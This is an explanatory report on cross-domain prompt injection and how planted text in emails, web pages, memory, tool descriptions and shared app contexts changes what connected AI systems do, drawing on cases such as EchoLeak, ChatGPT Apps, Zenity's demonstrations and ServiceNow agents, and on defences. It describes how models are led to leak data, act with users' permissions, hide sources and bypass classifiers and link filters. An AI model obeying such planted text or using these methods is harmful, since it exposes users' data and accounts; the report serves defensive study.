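# Cross-domain prompt injection (XPIA) and its spread between connected AI systems

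## What cross-domain prompt injection is

Prompt injection is text that makes a large language model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot, responds to text with text, and its developers have trained it to follow instructions in the text it receives. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the unintended instructions. In the indirect form, someone else plants them in a web page, an email or a shared document that the model reads while doing an ordinary task for an innocent user. Microsoft calls the indirect form cross-domain prompt injection, usually shortened to XPIA, where the A stands for "attack".

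Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page. The application fetches the page, joins its text to the request and passes both to the model. The page's author has added a few sentences, hidden from human visitors, that tell any AI reading them to search the user's documents and send what it finds to an outsider. The injection succeeds if the assistant does this, and the user may well still get the summary, which is all they asked for. Microsoft used a web page summary as its typical example when it described its defences in July 2025. It added that the attack needs no special file format, so a plain text file will do, and that images, audio and video can also carry it if the model accepts them. By then, indirect injection was already one of the most common techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to the company.

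### Why models confuse data with instructions

A model works from its context, meaning all the text it has before it when it produces its next output. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, writes the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. Here s is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions; u is the user's message; and d is everything else the application has pulled in, such as documents, web pages, tool replies, stored memories and messages from other AI systems. The model should follow s and u and treat d as material to work on. An attacker inserts some text x, either into u (a direct injection) or into one of the pieces of d (an indirect one). A fixed judge then decides whether the model's response R achieves the attacker's objective O against the wishes of the developer or the user. The attacker wants the x that makes this probability as large as possible:

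Pr[ JUDGE(R, O) = True ]

The definition uses a probability because a model's output is partly random, so the same attack can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. The usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of trials in which the attack succeeds. It estimates the probability only for the texts a tester tried, while the definition concerns the most effective text anyone could write. Even if the measured rate is low, an untried text could succeed much more often.

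Although s, u and d are separate in theory, the model receives them joined end to end. *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024) describes an assistant that summarises email. The developer has written a short instruction asking for a summary, with a gap where the software inserts the email. If the email ends with instructions, the finished prompt consists of instructions, an email and more instructions, and nothing in it shows that the last part came from the sender. The assistant can read mail but not write it, yet the attack could still make the user lose control of an account.

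Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, trace the problem to the way models take in text. A model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in a single sequence with no built-in boundaries. Conventional software can keep its code separate from the data it handles, but a model has no such partition because its instructions and data are both prose. Developers can put markers around the outside text, but the markers are more tokens in the same sequence, and the model follows them only as far as it has been trained to. Hines and colleagues point out that an attacker who learns an application's markers can write them too. Their own remedy, spotlighting, goes further by altering the outside text so that the model can recognise it.

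Zarfati's stronger claim, that the model has "no way to tell" whose instructions it is reading, is a little overstated. Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with a simple instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model, complied in somewhat more than half of the trials, and GPT-4 tended to comply less often. So models do pick up some cues about who is speaking, probably from position and wording, but an attacker can imitate all of them.

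An injection may be hard to recognize from its wording. Hines and colleagues observe that a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account is unremarkable when it comes from the account's owner but an attack when it appears in a document. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes detection as hard partly because the planted text often reads as harmless language and becomes malicious only in combination with the model's task. A filter that examines only the text misses the most useful information about it, its provenance (a record of where it came from and how far to trust it).

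### Agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol

If a chatbot can only reply to the user, an injection can distort its answer. An injection can do more harm in an agent, a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending email, editing files or calling other software. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and the values to give it. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. An injected instruction can therefore become an action taken with the user's permissions, and every tool result brings in more outside text. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy because an attacker tricks it into using authority that the attacker lacks.

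Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard led by Anthropic. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) explains that MCP saves developers from rewriting their connecting code whenever they change model provider or data source. An MCP server offers a set of tools, each with a name and a description, and the model reads the descriptions to decide which tool suits the request. These descriptions are also outside text, so an attacker who controls one can plant instructions in it, a variant that researchers call tool poisoning. The owner of a hosted server can also change a description after the user has approved the tool.

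*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* states that every successful attack of this kind requires untrusted data to flow from a source the attacker controls to a security-sensitive "sink", a point where it can do damage. The developer of a single application can at least try to list all its sources and sinks. With MCP, a user may connect a source from one company and a sink from another, and neither company necessarily knows the other is involved.

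### Where the name comes from

The software developer Simon Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, when the worry was about what users typed into applications built on GPT-3. A few months later, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker needs no access to the model as long as the model will fetch something the attacker has written. The paper demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools, and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

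Microsoft researchers were using "XPIA" by March 2024. Hines and colleagues use the acronym without spelling it out, and contrast it with UPIA, the user prompt injection attack, in which a malicious or curious user tries to get round the model's safety rules (most people call this jailbreaking). The most important difference is the victim. In a UPIA the user attacks the system, whereas in an XPIA a third party attacks the user, and the attacker's instructions run in the user's session with the user's credentials. The language also tends to differ, because a jailbreaker has to persuade the model to break its rules, while an XPIA may be one mild request buried in a long document.

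The earliest public use of "Cross-Domain Prompt Injection Attacks" appears to be Zarfati's announcement of 28 March 2024. That August, *A Brief Exploration of Data Exfiltration using GCG Suffixes* (2024) expanded the acronym as "Cross-Prompt Injection Attack". Microsoft still uses both versions. Its *Cross-domain Prompt Injection Attacks (XPIA)*, the documentation for one testing tool, uses the first, and its *XPIA*, the documentation for another, uses the second. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw that let a single email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, gives a third version, in which the A stands for "Attempt". All three mean the same thing. In January 2025, Willison (2025) found the acronym in use among Microsoft's security teams and hardly anywhere else. Its use has spread a little since then, and in 2026 CyberInsider used the "cross-domain" form for an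 outside researcher's work on Word documents.

The "cross" seems to come from cross-site scripting (XSS), a web attack in which an outsider gets their own script to run inside a trusted site's page. Zarfati writes that indirect attacks give an attacker control over an AI assistant much as XSS does over a browser, but he is comparing the attacks' effects and doesn't say that one name came from the other.

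### The wide sense and the narrow sense

Microsoft uses "cross-domain" for every indirect injection, including the simplest case, where one assistant reads one malicious page. This report is mainly about a narrower case, where content injected into one system changes the behaviour of another system connected to it. We call this a "cross-system effect".

The narrow case was described as early as the wide one. Greshake and colleagues already described a model in one application writing an injection into a memory that other applications share. In 2023, ChatGPT supported plugins, which let the model use outside services. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* reported that hidden instructions in a page read through one plugin could trigger a different one. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who demonstrated this, called it "Cross Plugin Request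 Forgery" in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on his blog, Embrace the Red. He named it after cross-site request forgery, in which one website causes a visitor's browser to send unwanted requests to another.

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) proposes the term "cross-session stored prompt injection" for influence that enters in one session, persists in stored state, and alters the model's behavior only after it returns to the context in a later session. This can all happen within a single product, with no cross-system effect, but there may be one if two products read the same store.

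### Accidents and borderline cases

Cross-domain prompt injection can happen without an attacker. Hines and colleagues describe "accidental" XPIA, in which a model acts on instructions that someone wrote for a human reader. For example, an office memo might ask all staff to delete an old folder, and an agent asked only to summarise the memo might delete it. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that retrieved text had already set off hostile chatbot replies with no adversary involved, and *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, includes an example of what it calls unintentional prompt injection. These accidents matter when choosing a defence, because a detector that looks for malice would miss the memo, while a rule that stops outside text from triggering deletions would prevent both accidental and malicious ones.

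The term's core meaning is more settled than its borderline cases. Greshake and colleagues count tricking a user into pasting text as one way to deliver an indirect injection. Microsoft (2026), writing about ways to corrupt an assistant's memory, classifies the same trick as social engineering. It applies the XPIA label to instructions embedded in documents, emails and web pages, and lists separately a link that opens the assistant with a prompt already filled in. Some attacks on agents fall outside the definition. Willison (2026) accepted a reader's correction that an exploit he had written about was not a classic prompt injection, because the fault lay in the environment around the agent and the model never followed any instructions from the malicious website.

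### The harms, and when an injection counts as a vulnerability

Microsoft's July 2025 account describes two main kinds of harm. One is data leakage, or exfiltration, in which the model gathers data the user can access, such as documents or past conversations, and the attacker receives it. The data can leave through an image that the user's browser loads, a link the user clicks or a tool that writes to a public place. It can also leave one bit at a time if the attacker can observe whether the agent used a certain tool.

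The other kind is unintended action, and its extent depends on what the application can do. An assistant that can run commands may run an attacker's commands with the user's permissions. An assistant that can send email may send phishing links to the user's colleagues. These emails pass the standard checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account. A colleague's own assistant may then read the message, so the attack could spread to another system.

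Greshake and colleagues list more threats, including fraud, slanted or false summaries, concealed sources and making a service unusable. Some of these fit neither of Microsoft's categories very well.

Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact on the user, such as leaked data or an unintended action. Influencing the output is not enough, because people include text in a model's input precisely to do that. To make this judgment, Microsoft uses its "AI bug bar", a severity scale first published in August 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). The scale includes a category called "Inference Manipulation", which Microsoft defines as manipulating a model's response to individual requests without modifying the model itself.

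That rule is sensible for a company sorting bug reports, but a count of vulnerabilities based on it leaves out injections that steered a model without doing recognised damage. The rule is also harder to apply to a chain of products than to a single one. If planted text survives in a harmless-looking summary from one system and does its damage in a second system that reads the summary, it is debatable whether the first system had a vulnerability.

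### The same-origin policy

Web browsers had a related problem in the 1990s, and people have since often cited the solution in arguments about AI systems. Netscape introduced the same-origin policy in Navigator 2.02 in 1995, shortly after web pages gained the ability to run scripts. An origin is the combination of a scheme (such as http or https), a host name and a port number. A script in one page may read another page's data only if all three match.

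Suppose a user is logged in to a bank in one tab and opens a malicious site in another. The browser attaches the user's login credentials to any request to the bank, so without the same-origin policy, a script on the malicious site could request the account page and read the response. The policy makes the browser withhold the response from the script.

The browser determines a page's origin from the address it loaded and enforces the rule in its own code, which the page cannot rewrite. The page's description of itself has no effect. A language model's context has no equivalent by default. Once an application has joined a web page to a user's request, any label distinguishing the two is also part of the text.

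The policy restricts what scripts can read but does not stop them from sending requests, so sites need separate protection against cross-site request forgery. Cross-site scripting bypasses the policy entirely, because a script that runs inside the bank's page has the bank's origin. Strict separation also breaks many legitimate services, so browser makers added ways to relax it, including letting a site list the other origins that may read its data.

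## How injected content in one system changes another

AI systems pass text to one another without a check comparable to a browser's, which uses the address each page came from to keep one site's script away from another site's data. Researchers have documented five routes by which text planted in one AI system changes what another does. The systems may share a context, or one may take the other's output as its input. A later session may read the planted text back from storage. A weak agent may hand the attacker's task to a stronger one, or the description of a shared tool may contain the instructions. Injected text can also include an instruction to copy itself onward, but none of these routes requires one.

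### Several apps in one context

In October 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Apps, which lets other companies' applications run inside a ChatGPT conversation. A user who has connected a flight app and a calendar app can ask for a flight to Tokyo and then ask ChatGPT to add the departure to the calendar. This works because both apps share one context, so the model can read the flight app's results when it fills in the calendar entry. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) investigated what a malicious app could do to a legitimate one that shares its context.

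Each app is an MCP server that its developer hosts. Once the user connects an app, the model can call it in any later conversation, even if the user doesn't name it. OpenAI also provides a function that lets an app send a message to the model. A language-learning app uses it to request a review sentence after a vocabulary quiz, and a recipe app uses it to ask about substitute ingredients. The message stays in the shared context for the rest of the conversation, so the model can still read it when using other apps.

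In the paper's main example, a user planning a trip has connected a malicious attractions finder and a legitimate hotel-booking app to a model. The user asks for viewpoints near Tokyo. The attractions finder returns a genuine list, but also sends the model a false message that the user is really going to Osaka and wants hotels there. The user sees the list and a bland closing line. When the user asks for hotels, perhaps several turns later, the model calls the hotel app with Osaka as the location, and the user may book a room in the wrong city.

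This is an example of a confused deputy, an idea that goes back to a 1988 paper by Hardy. The attacker is the developer of the attractions finder, the deputy is the model, and the victims are the user and the hotel app. Only the model can call the hotel app's tools, so the attacker has to get the model to do it. In cross-site request forgery, an older attack of the same family, the deputy is a web server that acts on a cookie the browser attaches to the forged request. A language model instead acts on its reading of a conversation, and here the attacker has written part of that conversation.

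The hotel app can do little about this, because it receives a valid search for a real city from the model that normally calls it, and it answers correctly. The user will probably blame the hotel app or assume that ChatGPT hallucinated. As Wang and colleagues point out, a user who thinks the model made an error has no reason to report a security problem.

They also tried a more aggressive form of the attack, in which the app's message contains an instruction for the model to call the honest app immediately with values the attacker chose. This could cause more damage if the honest app can confirm bookings or send messages. But the user is more likely to notice an action they never requested, and the attack fails if the model does not start tool calls on its own.

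The researchers wrote both apps and tested six models that ChatGPT offered in May 2026: o3, two versions of GPT 5.2, and one version each of GPT 5.3, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5. Both forms of the attack succeeded on all six. One GPT 5.2 version needed a reworded message because it treated text from the app as if the user had typed it. This made the attack easier to write, since the researchers could word the message as the user correcting a mistake.

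The six-out-of-six result is less conclusive than it sounds because the researchers don't report success rates. They ran several fresh conversations for each model and each form of the attack, but say only that the attack succeeded. Readers can't tell whether it works almost every time or only occasionally, or whether the newer models resist it better. The hotel app had a single tool, and neither app had to pass OpenAI's review before being listed in its store.

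An attacker can also make the attack harder to notice. ChatGPT ranks the text in its context, with the platform's instructions at the top, the user's messages below them, and text from tools at the bottom. The message function accepts undocumented options, not needed for the basic attack, that move an app's message to the top rank and keep it out of the chat window.

The store grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 in early May 2026, with 369 added in March alone. Wang and colleagues analysed the code that apps send to the user's browser and found that 75 apps, or 8.4% of the catalogue, use the message function. The samples they checked by hand were all harmless, and they found no outside developer using the undocumented options, which gives no sign that anyone is carrying out the attack. The figures suggest that OpenAI would break many ordinary apps if it removed the function. Store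 reviewers would also have trouble spotting misuse, because some apps assemble their messages at run time from text on the developer's server, which the developer can change after the review.

Wang and colleagues would prefer to give each app a separate context, but OpenAI ruled their report out of scope for its bug bounty programme. The researchers expect the shared context to allow worse attacks than a misdirected hotel search. For example, an injected message might get the model to reveal the results it has already read from every connected app, though they did not test this.

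### One system's output as another's input

Two systems can affect each other without sharing a conversation. Business software routinely moves content from web forms into databases and from mail servers into search indexes, and most of this software treats the content only as data. An AI system that later reads the content may treat some of it as instructions.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at the security company Aim Security found in January 2025, shows how an outsider's text can reach an AI system through email. To answer an employee's question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats and puts whatever looks relevant into the model's context, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can put questions to Copilot, but anyone can add to the material it searches by sending an employee an email.

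The attack began with one such email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the email seemed relevant, so Copilot retrieved it along with internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out sensitive information from its context, and put it in the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then automatically requested the image, which sent the information to the attacker. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to click on anything, although they do have to use Copilot.

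Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack on behalf of the team that found it, and lists four protections that failed:

- Microsoft's XPIA classifier, which is supposed to catch injections before they reach the model, passed the email because it read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI.
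- A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise every way of writing a link.
- The browser would load images only from an approved list of sites, but a Microsoft service on the list could fetch content from elsewhere.
- Copilot normally names its sources, but it obeyed an instruction to leave the email out.

The classifier was the only defence meant to keep the injection from reaching the model. The link filter and the list of approved sites were meant to stop data from leaving, and they failed for reasons familiar to web developers. If either had worked, it would have prevented this leak, but the model would still have followed instructions in an outsider's email.

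Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that runs a more privileged one to reach protected files. This is another confused deputy problem, with Copilot as the deputy and the sender as the attacker. Ravia wants a narrower term than "prompt injection" because he thinks it gives defenders something more specific to look for. The email was hard to classify because its wording could easily have been meant for a person. He thinks the sign of an attack was that a message from outside the company referred to information well beyond its own contents.

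The repair took about five months. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Microsoft released a first fix in April 2025, and new problems came to light in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final, server-side fix to May and the public disclosure to 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had dealt with it before it affected any customers, and Ravia writes that Aim knew of no affected customers either. Microsoft is in the best position to know, but it also has an interest in saying that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral's case study cannot independently confirm this, because it relies on Aim's account for most of the details.

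EchoLeak took place almost entirely within Microsoft's products, so Microsoft could repair the whole chain. Other attacks spread between different companies' products. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* covers several that the security firm Zenity demonstrated in August 2025. In one, a ticket in the issue tracker Jira caused the coding tool Cursor to run code on a developer's computer, which could expose passwords and keys stored there. In another, a document shared to a user's Google Drive led ChatGPT to search for access keys and send them to an outside server.

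In Zenity's demonstration against Salesforce, the attacker filled in an enquiry form on a company's website, which created records in the company's customer database. When a salesperson asked Salesforce's Einstein assistant for the latest cases, the assistant read the planted records and replaced customers' email addresses with addresses at a domain the attacker controlled. Any program that then used the database to write to a customer would have sent the message to the attacker, even if the program contained no language model. Salesforce said it fixed the flaw in July 2025. Zenity sells security products for AI agents and chose the conditions for all of these demonstrations, but they agree with EchoLeak on the main point. The system that accepted the attacker's text worked normally, and the trouble began when an AI system read the stored text.

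### Stored state that a later session reads back

In the cases above, the attacker's text waits somewhere until an AI system fetches it. An agent can also save the text itself, in a memory entry or a file that it will consult in later sessions. Such an item is a persistent carrier. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, the paper that proposed the term "cross-session stored prompt injection", compares this to stored cross-site scripting, in which a website saves an attacker's script and later serves it to other visitors. It divides the attack into four stages:

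1. **Injection:** the attacker's text enters the system through an ordinary interface.
2. **Persistence:** the text, or something derived from it, remains in storage after the session ends.
3. **Incorporation:** a later session loads the stored item into its context.
4. **Activation:** the item changes the model's answer or actions in the way the attacker wanted.

An attack can survive even if the stored version differs from the original. An agent may summarise a document before saving it, and the attack can still work if the summary keeps the injected instruction.

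The researchers built a test set of 486 cases in simulated shopping, travel and finance settings. The agent had a memory, a file workspace and 14 tools. In each case, it first received an adversarial request and could write to storage. The researchers then ended the session and kept only the stored state. They gave the agent an innocent request in a new session and checked whether the stored item affected the outcome. They ran every case three times on each of five models: GLM-5.1, GPT-5 mini, MiniMax-M2.7, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

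Let N be the number of attempts, N_W the number in which the agent wrote the item to storage, N_I the number in which a later session then loaded it, and N_A the number in which it finally had the intended effect. The success rate for the whole attack is the product of three rates:

N_A / N = (N_W / N) × (N_I / N_W) × (N_A / N_I)

The paper measures injection and persistence together, since a successful write shows that both have happened. Averaged over all models and settings, the results were:

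| Stage | Success rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Injection and persistence | 77.4% | all attempts |
| Incorporation | 86.3% | successful writes |
| Activation | 64.6% | successful incorporations |
| Whole attack | 41.9% | all attempts |

(Multiplying the three averages gives about 43%. The small difference arises because the researchers worked out the whole-attack rate separately for each model and setting before averaging.)

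The models failed at different stages. In the shopping setting, GLM-5.1 wrote the attacker's text to storage in only 37% of attempts, but the attack succeeded every time a later session loaded that text. Llama-3.1-8B wrote it in 96% of attempts but acted on it in only 40% of the cases where it was loaded later. The full attack succeeded at fairly similar rates, about 35% for GLM-5.1 and 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, but a developer would need to fix different things in each. The highest full-attack rate, about 74%, was for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the finance setting.

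Where the agent saved the text also affected whether it reached later contexts. Text in stores that load automatically at the start of every session always did. Text that the agent had to search for came back only about half the time, usually because the agent never ran the search. An attacker would therefore do best to get text into whatever the agent always reads.

The attacker's aim made an even bigger difference. Attempts to plant a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, attempts to change the agent's actions 35.5%, and attempts to change its preferences, such as how it chose between products, only 6.8%. The models seem to accept stored text readily as information but keep to the criteria the user or developer gave them. This offers some protection, but a false fact can still do a lot of harm, for example if it gives the wrong bank details for a supplier. False facts are also harder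 for filters to detect, because they need not contain an instruction. The best of the four open-source filters the researchers tried flagged 14.8% of the attacks when the text first arrived and 36.2% when it reappeared. The other three did considerably worse.

These numbers may be higher than an attacker could expect in practice. The agent received the adversarial text as a request, which probably leads to more writes than a sentence buried in a long document would. Both sessions also ran on the same agent, so the experiment shows that influence can last from one session to the next but does not measure spread between products. The same mechanism would produce a cross-system effect if a second product read the same memory or files, since the incorporation stage would then be a hop between systems. We don't know how often that would succeed, because the second product might load different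 items and use a different model.

### An agent that recruits a stronger one

Developers often limit the damage from an injection by giving the agent that reads outside text very few tools. This works less well if the agent can send requests to other agents.

ServiceNow sells software for running help desks and other internal company services, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents to that software. If an agent can't complete a task alone, a component called the orchestrator looks for another agent that can. By default, agents that a company publishes in the same place join one team, and the orchestrator can find all of them. The security company AppOmni published its researcher Aaron Costello's account of what he called "second-order" prompt injection through this feature.

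Costello set up a user who could create help-desk tickets but could not read anyone else's. The user created a ticket whose description contained instructions to copy in the contents of a restricted ticket. An administrator then gave the new ticket to an agent that read and categorised tickets. That agent could not carry out the instructions, so the platform brought in a second agent that could read and edit records. The second agent copied the restricted text into the user's ticket, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

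By default, Now Assist agents act with the permissions of the person who started the task. That person was the administrator, so text from one of the least privileged users took effect with the administrator's permissions. Someone who had checked the ticket-reading agent alone would have found nothing alarming, because by itself it could do little more than read and summarise. But through the other agents on its team, it could do anything they could.

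The Hacker News (2025) reported the findings that November. ServiceNow said the system was working as intended and revised its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. Costello largely agreed that the model was not at fault and described the result as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, and its article describes individual successes but doesn't give the number of failed attempts. Still, ServiceNow defended the behaviour as a feature, which is good evidence that it is real. According to Costello, the attack works only if the powerful agent's tools can run without a person approving each action, and a company can change that setting or put its agents on separate teams.

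All the agents in this case belonged to one product. The attacker's text crossed a boundary between two permission levels without breaking any access rule. The rules barred the attacker's account from reading the restricted ticket, and that account never tried to.

### Instructions in a tool's description

Microsoft classes tool poisoning as a form of XPIA. Tool descriptions are useful to attackers because users generally don't see them, but the model must read them before it calls any tool. If someone connects tools from several suppliers, a malicious description from one can therefore influence how the model uses the others' tools.

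Asking the user to approve each tool gives limited protection, because the server's owner can rewrite the tool's description after the user approves it, and the approval still covers the new text. Some researchers call this a "rug pull".

Wang and colleagues tested ten ways for an app to put text in front of GPT 5.5 in ChatGPT and confirmed that instructions in a tool's description changed what the model did. They also put instructions in the structured data that an app returns from a tool call. That text reached the model, but the model did not follow the instructions in any version they tried. They suggest that the model's safety training may have blocked the attack. Separately, they rate a tool's description at a developer's level of trust, while the result of a call arrives as tool output.

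This was a survey of possible channels on one model, without success rates or closely matched wording, so it can't show how much safer tool results are than descriptions. A better attack might also overcome the model's resistance. The app's developer writes both the description and the result, and both come from the same server. If the model trusts the description more, their authorship doesn't justify the difference.

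### Trust in the channel

The other routes involve versions of the same mistake, in which a system treated text according to the channel it arrived through, even though the attacker could write to that channel. Copilot searched an outsider's email because it was in an employee's mailbox. The agents in the stored-injection tests loaded certain items every session because of where they were stored, and ServiceNow's agents used the permissions of the administrator who had started the task.

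Information about where the text came from usually existed at the start. An email comes with a sender's address, ServiceNow had a record of the permissions of the user who owned the planted ticket, and ChatGPT receives each app's message from that app. This information stopped being used as the text moved along. Wang and colleagues describe ChatGPT's context as flat and untagged, because it ranks text by role but cannot reliably tell one app's text from another's. Storage can make the problem worse. If an agent saves its own summary of an attacker's document, the summary may look like the agent's own conclusion in a later session.

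Whether models follow an instruction depends partly on its content, not only on the channel it arrives through. GPT 5.5 resisted instructions in tool results, and the models in the stored-injection tests mostly kept their preferences even when they accepted false facts from the same stores. But in Wang and colleagues' example, the request is for a hotel search in Osaka, which is reasonable in itself and is a problem only because of who made it.

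A record of where content came from would protect the user only if something acted on it. Wang and colleagues think OpenAI would have to train its models to respect such a record, because instructing them to do so would not be enough. Alternatively, ordinary software outside the model could check the record and block the action, whatever the model has decided.

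## The case for fixing the model

Planted text does harm only if a model acts on it, whichever route it takes into a second system. The hotel search in Osaka, the leak from Copilot and the copied ServiceNow ticket all happened because a model followed text that it should only have read, or accepted it as true. If models reliably resisted such text, none of the five routes would be much use to an attacker.

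A fix in the model would also protect the many applications that use it as each moved to the improved version, including those whose developers had never heard of prompt injection. It would cover combinations of tools that nobody planned, too. When a user connects two companies' MCP servers, the model reads the text from both, so the fix would apply to both.

OpenAI says it wants "AI that recognizes prompt injections and doesn't fall for them." *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), its post about the agent in its web browser, gives a reason. The agent may encounter hostile instructions in emails, attachments, calendar invitations, forums and any web page, which the company calls an "effectively unbounded surface area". Nobody can vet all of those sources in advance, but OpenAI can train the model that reads them.

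The companies that invest in this approach also use other defenses. OpenAI monitors its agents and has them ask for confirmation before some purchases and emails. Anthropic runs separate safeguards around its browser agent. Microsoft assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to design its products so that these do no damage. So the disagreement is mostly about how much protection to expect from the model and how much of a system's security should depend on it.

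### Training a model to rank its sources

OpenAI's main training method of this kind is Instruction Hierarchy. An application labels each piece of text with a role, such as system, user or tool, and the model learns to give some roles more authority than others. This kind of training generally uses examples in which text from a low-ranking source conflicts with an instruction from a higher-ranking one, and it rewards the model for following the higher-ranking instruction. Over many examples, the model should learn to treat a command in a tool's reply as information about the reply.

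*IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) summarises two related methods from academic research. StruQ trains a model on structured queries that keep the prompt and the data in separate parts. SecAlign uses preference optimisation, in which the model learns from comparisons between a better and a worse response to the same input. In SecAlign, the better response carries on with the user's task despite the injection.

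OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newest flagship model resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. Those were direct attacks, in which the user tries to overrule the developer. They are the easier case for this method because the application can identify which text came from the user.

The ranking works only if text is labeled with the correct rank. If an attacker can get text into the context with a higher rank, as Wang and colleagues did with undocumented options in ChatGPT, even a perfectly trained model will give that text more authority than it deserves. The ranking also covers instructions but not factual claims, so a model could ignore every command in outside text and still act on a planted false fact, the kind of attack that worked best in the stored-injection experiments.

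### Marking outside text

Spotlighting, the technique that Hines and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the model unchanged and makes outside text look different from everything else in the context. It has three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts a marker before and after the outside text.
- **Datamarking** replaces every space in the text with a special character, so that the signal runs all the way through.
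- **Encoding** rewrites the text in a standard scheme such as base64, which a capable model can decode as it reads.

In each version, the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in the altered text.

The researchers tested spotlighting on the same 1,000 documents with planted keyword instructions. Telling GPT-3.5-Turbo to ignore such instructions had almost no effect. Adding delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate. Datamarking reduced it from about 50% to 3.1% when the model summarised a document, and left it at 8% when the model answered questions about one. Datamarking also caused no measurable loss on four standard language tests. Encoding reduced the rate the most, to zero for summaries and 1.8% for questions, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did noticeably worse at its ordinary work when it had to decode the text first. GPT-4 handled encoded text well,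 so the researchers recommended encoding only for the strongest models of the time.

These results matter to the history of the subject, but they provide little evidence of how marking would fare against a determined attacker. Every document carried a variation on one easy attack, and none of the attacks was adapted to the marking. Hines and colleagues thought absolute success rates were hard to interpret and put more weight on the differences between defences.

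An adaptive attack, one designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test. Microsoft ran a public contest called LLMail-Inject, in which people tried to get injections past the defences of an email assistant. Chen and colleagues count 208,095 different submissions from 839 participants, or about 250 each. (Microsoft reports more than 370,000 prompts, which probably includes duplicates.) An attacker with a goal will likewise try hundreds of different approaches, and needs only one to succeed.

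### Screening the input

A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that examines text before the main model acts on it. Microsoft trained its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it as new techniques appear. When it flags something, the application has to block the prompt or take another defensive step.

Classifiers add protection without changing the main model, but they have done badly in some of the most important cases. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's XPIA classifier, and even the best filter in the stored-injection experiments missed most attacks. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. A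 trained classifier generalises better than a list, but it still learns from past attacks.

Microsoft has also developed TaskTracker, which checks the main model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading, for signs that outside text has pulled the model away from its task. This could catch an attack with harmless-looking wording, because the signal comes from the text's effect on the model. Microsoft still describes reliable, deterministic detection of injections as an open research problem.

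### Training against an automated attacker

Human testers can find weaknesses, but they can't write enough varied attacks to train a large model, so OpenAI built a language model to attack its browser agent. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can use this record to revise and retest the injection several times before choosing a final version. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the strategies that succeeded.

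This attacker can produce attacks that take dozens of steps. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email in the inbox leads the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI uses the attacks that work to train new versions of the agent and to find weak points in its own monitoring. The company expects to stay ahead of outsiders partly because its attacker can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't release.

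OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a later system that trains an attacker and a group of defending models at the same time. The attacker, GPT-Red, earns a reward when it causes a real failure, such as a successful injection. The defenders earn theirs by resisting the attack and completing the original task. Without the second condition, a defender could get a perfect score by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

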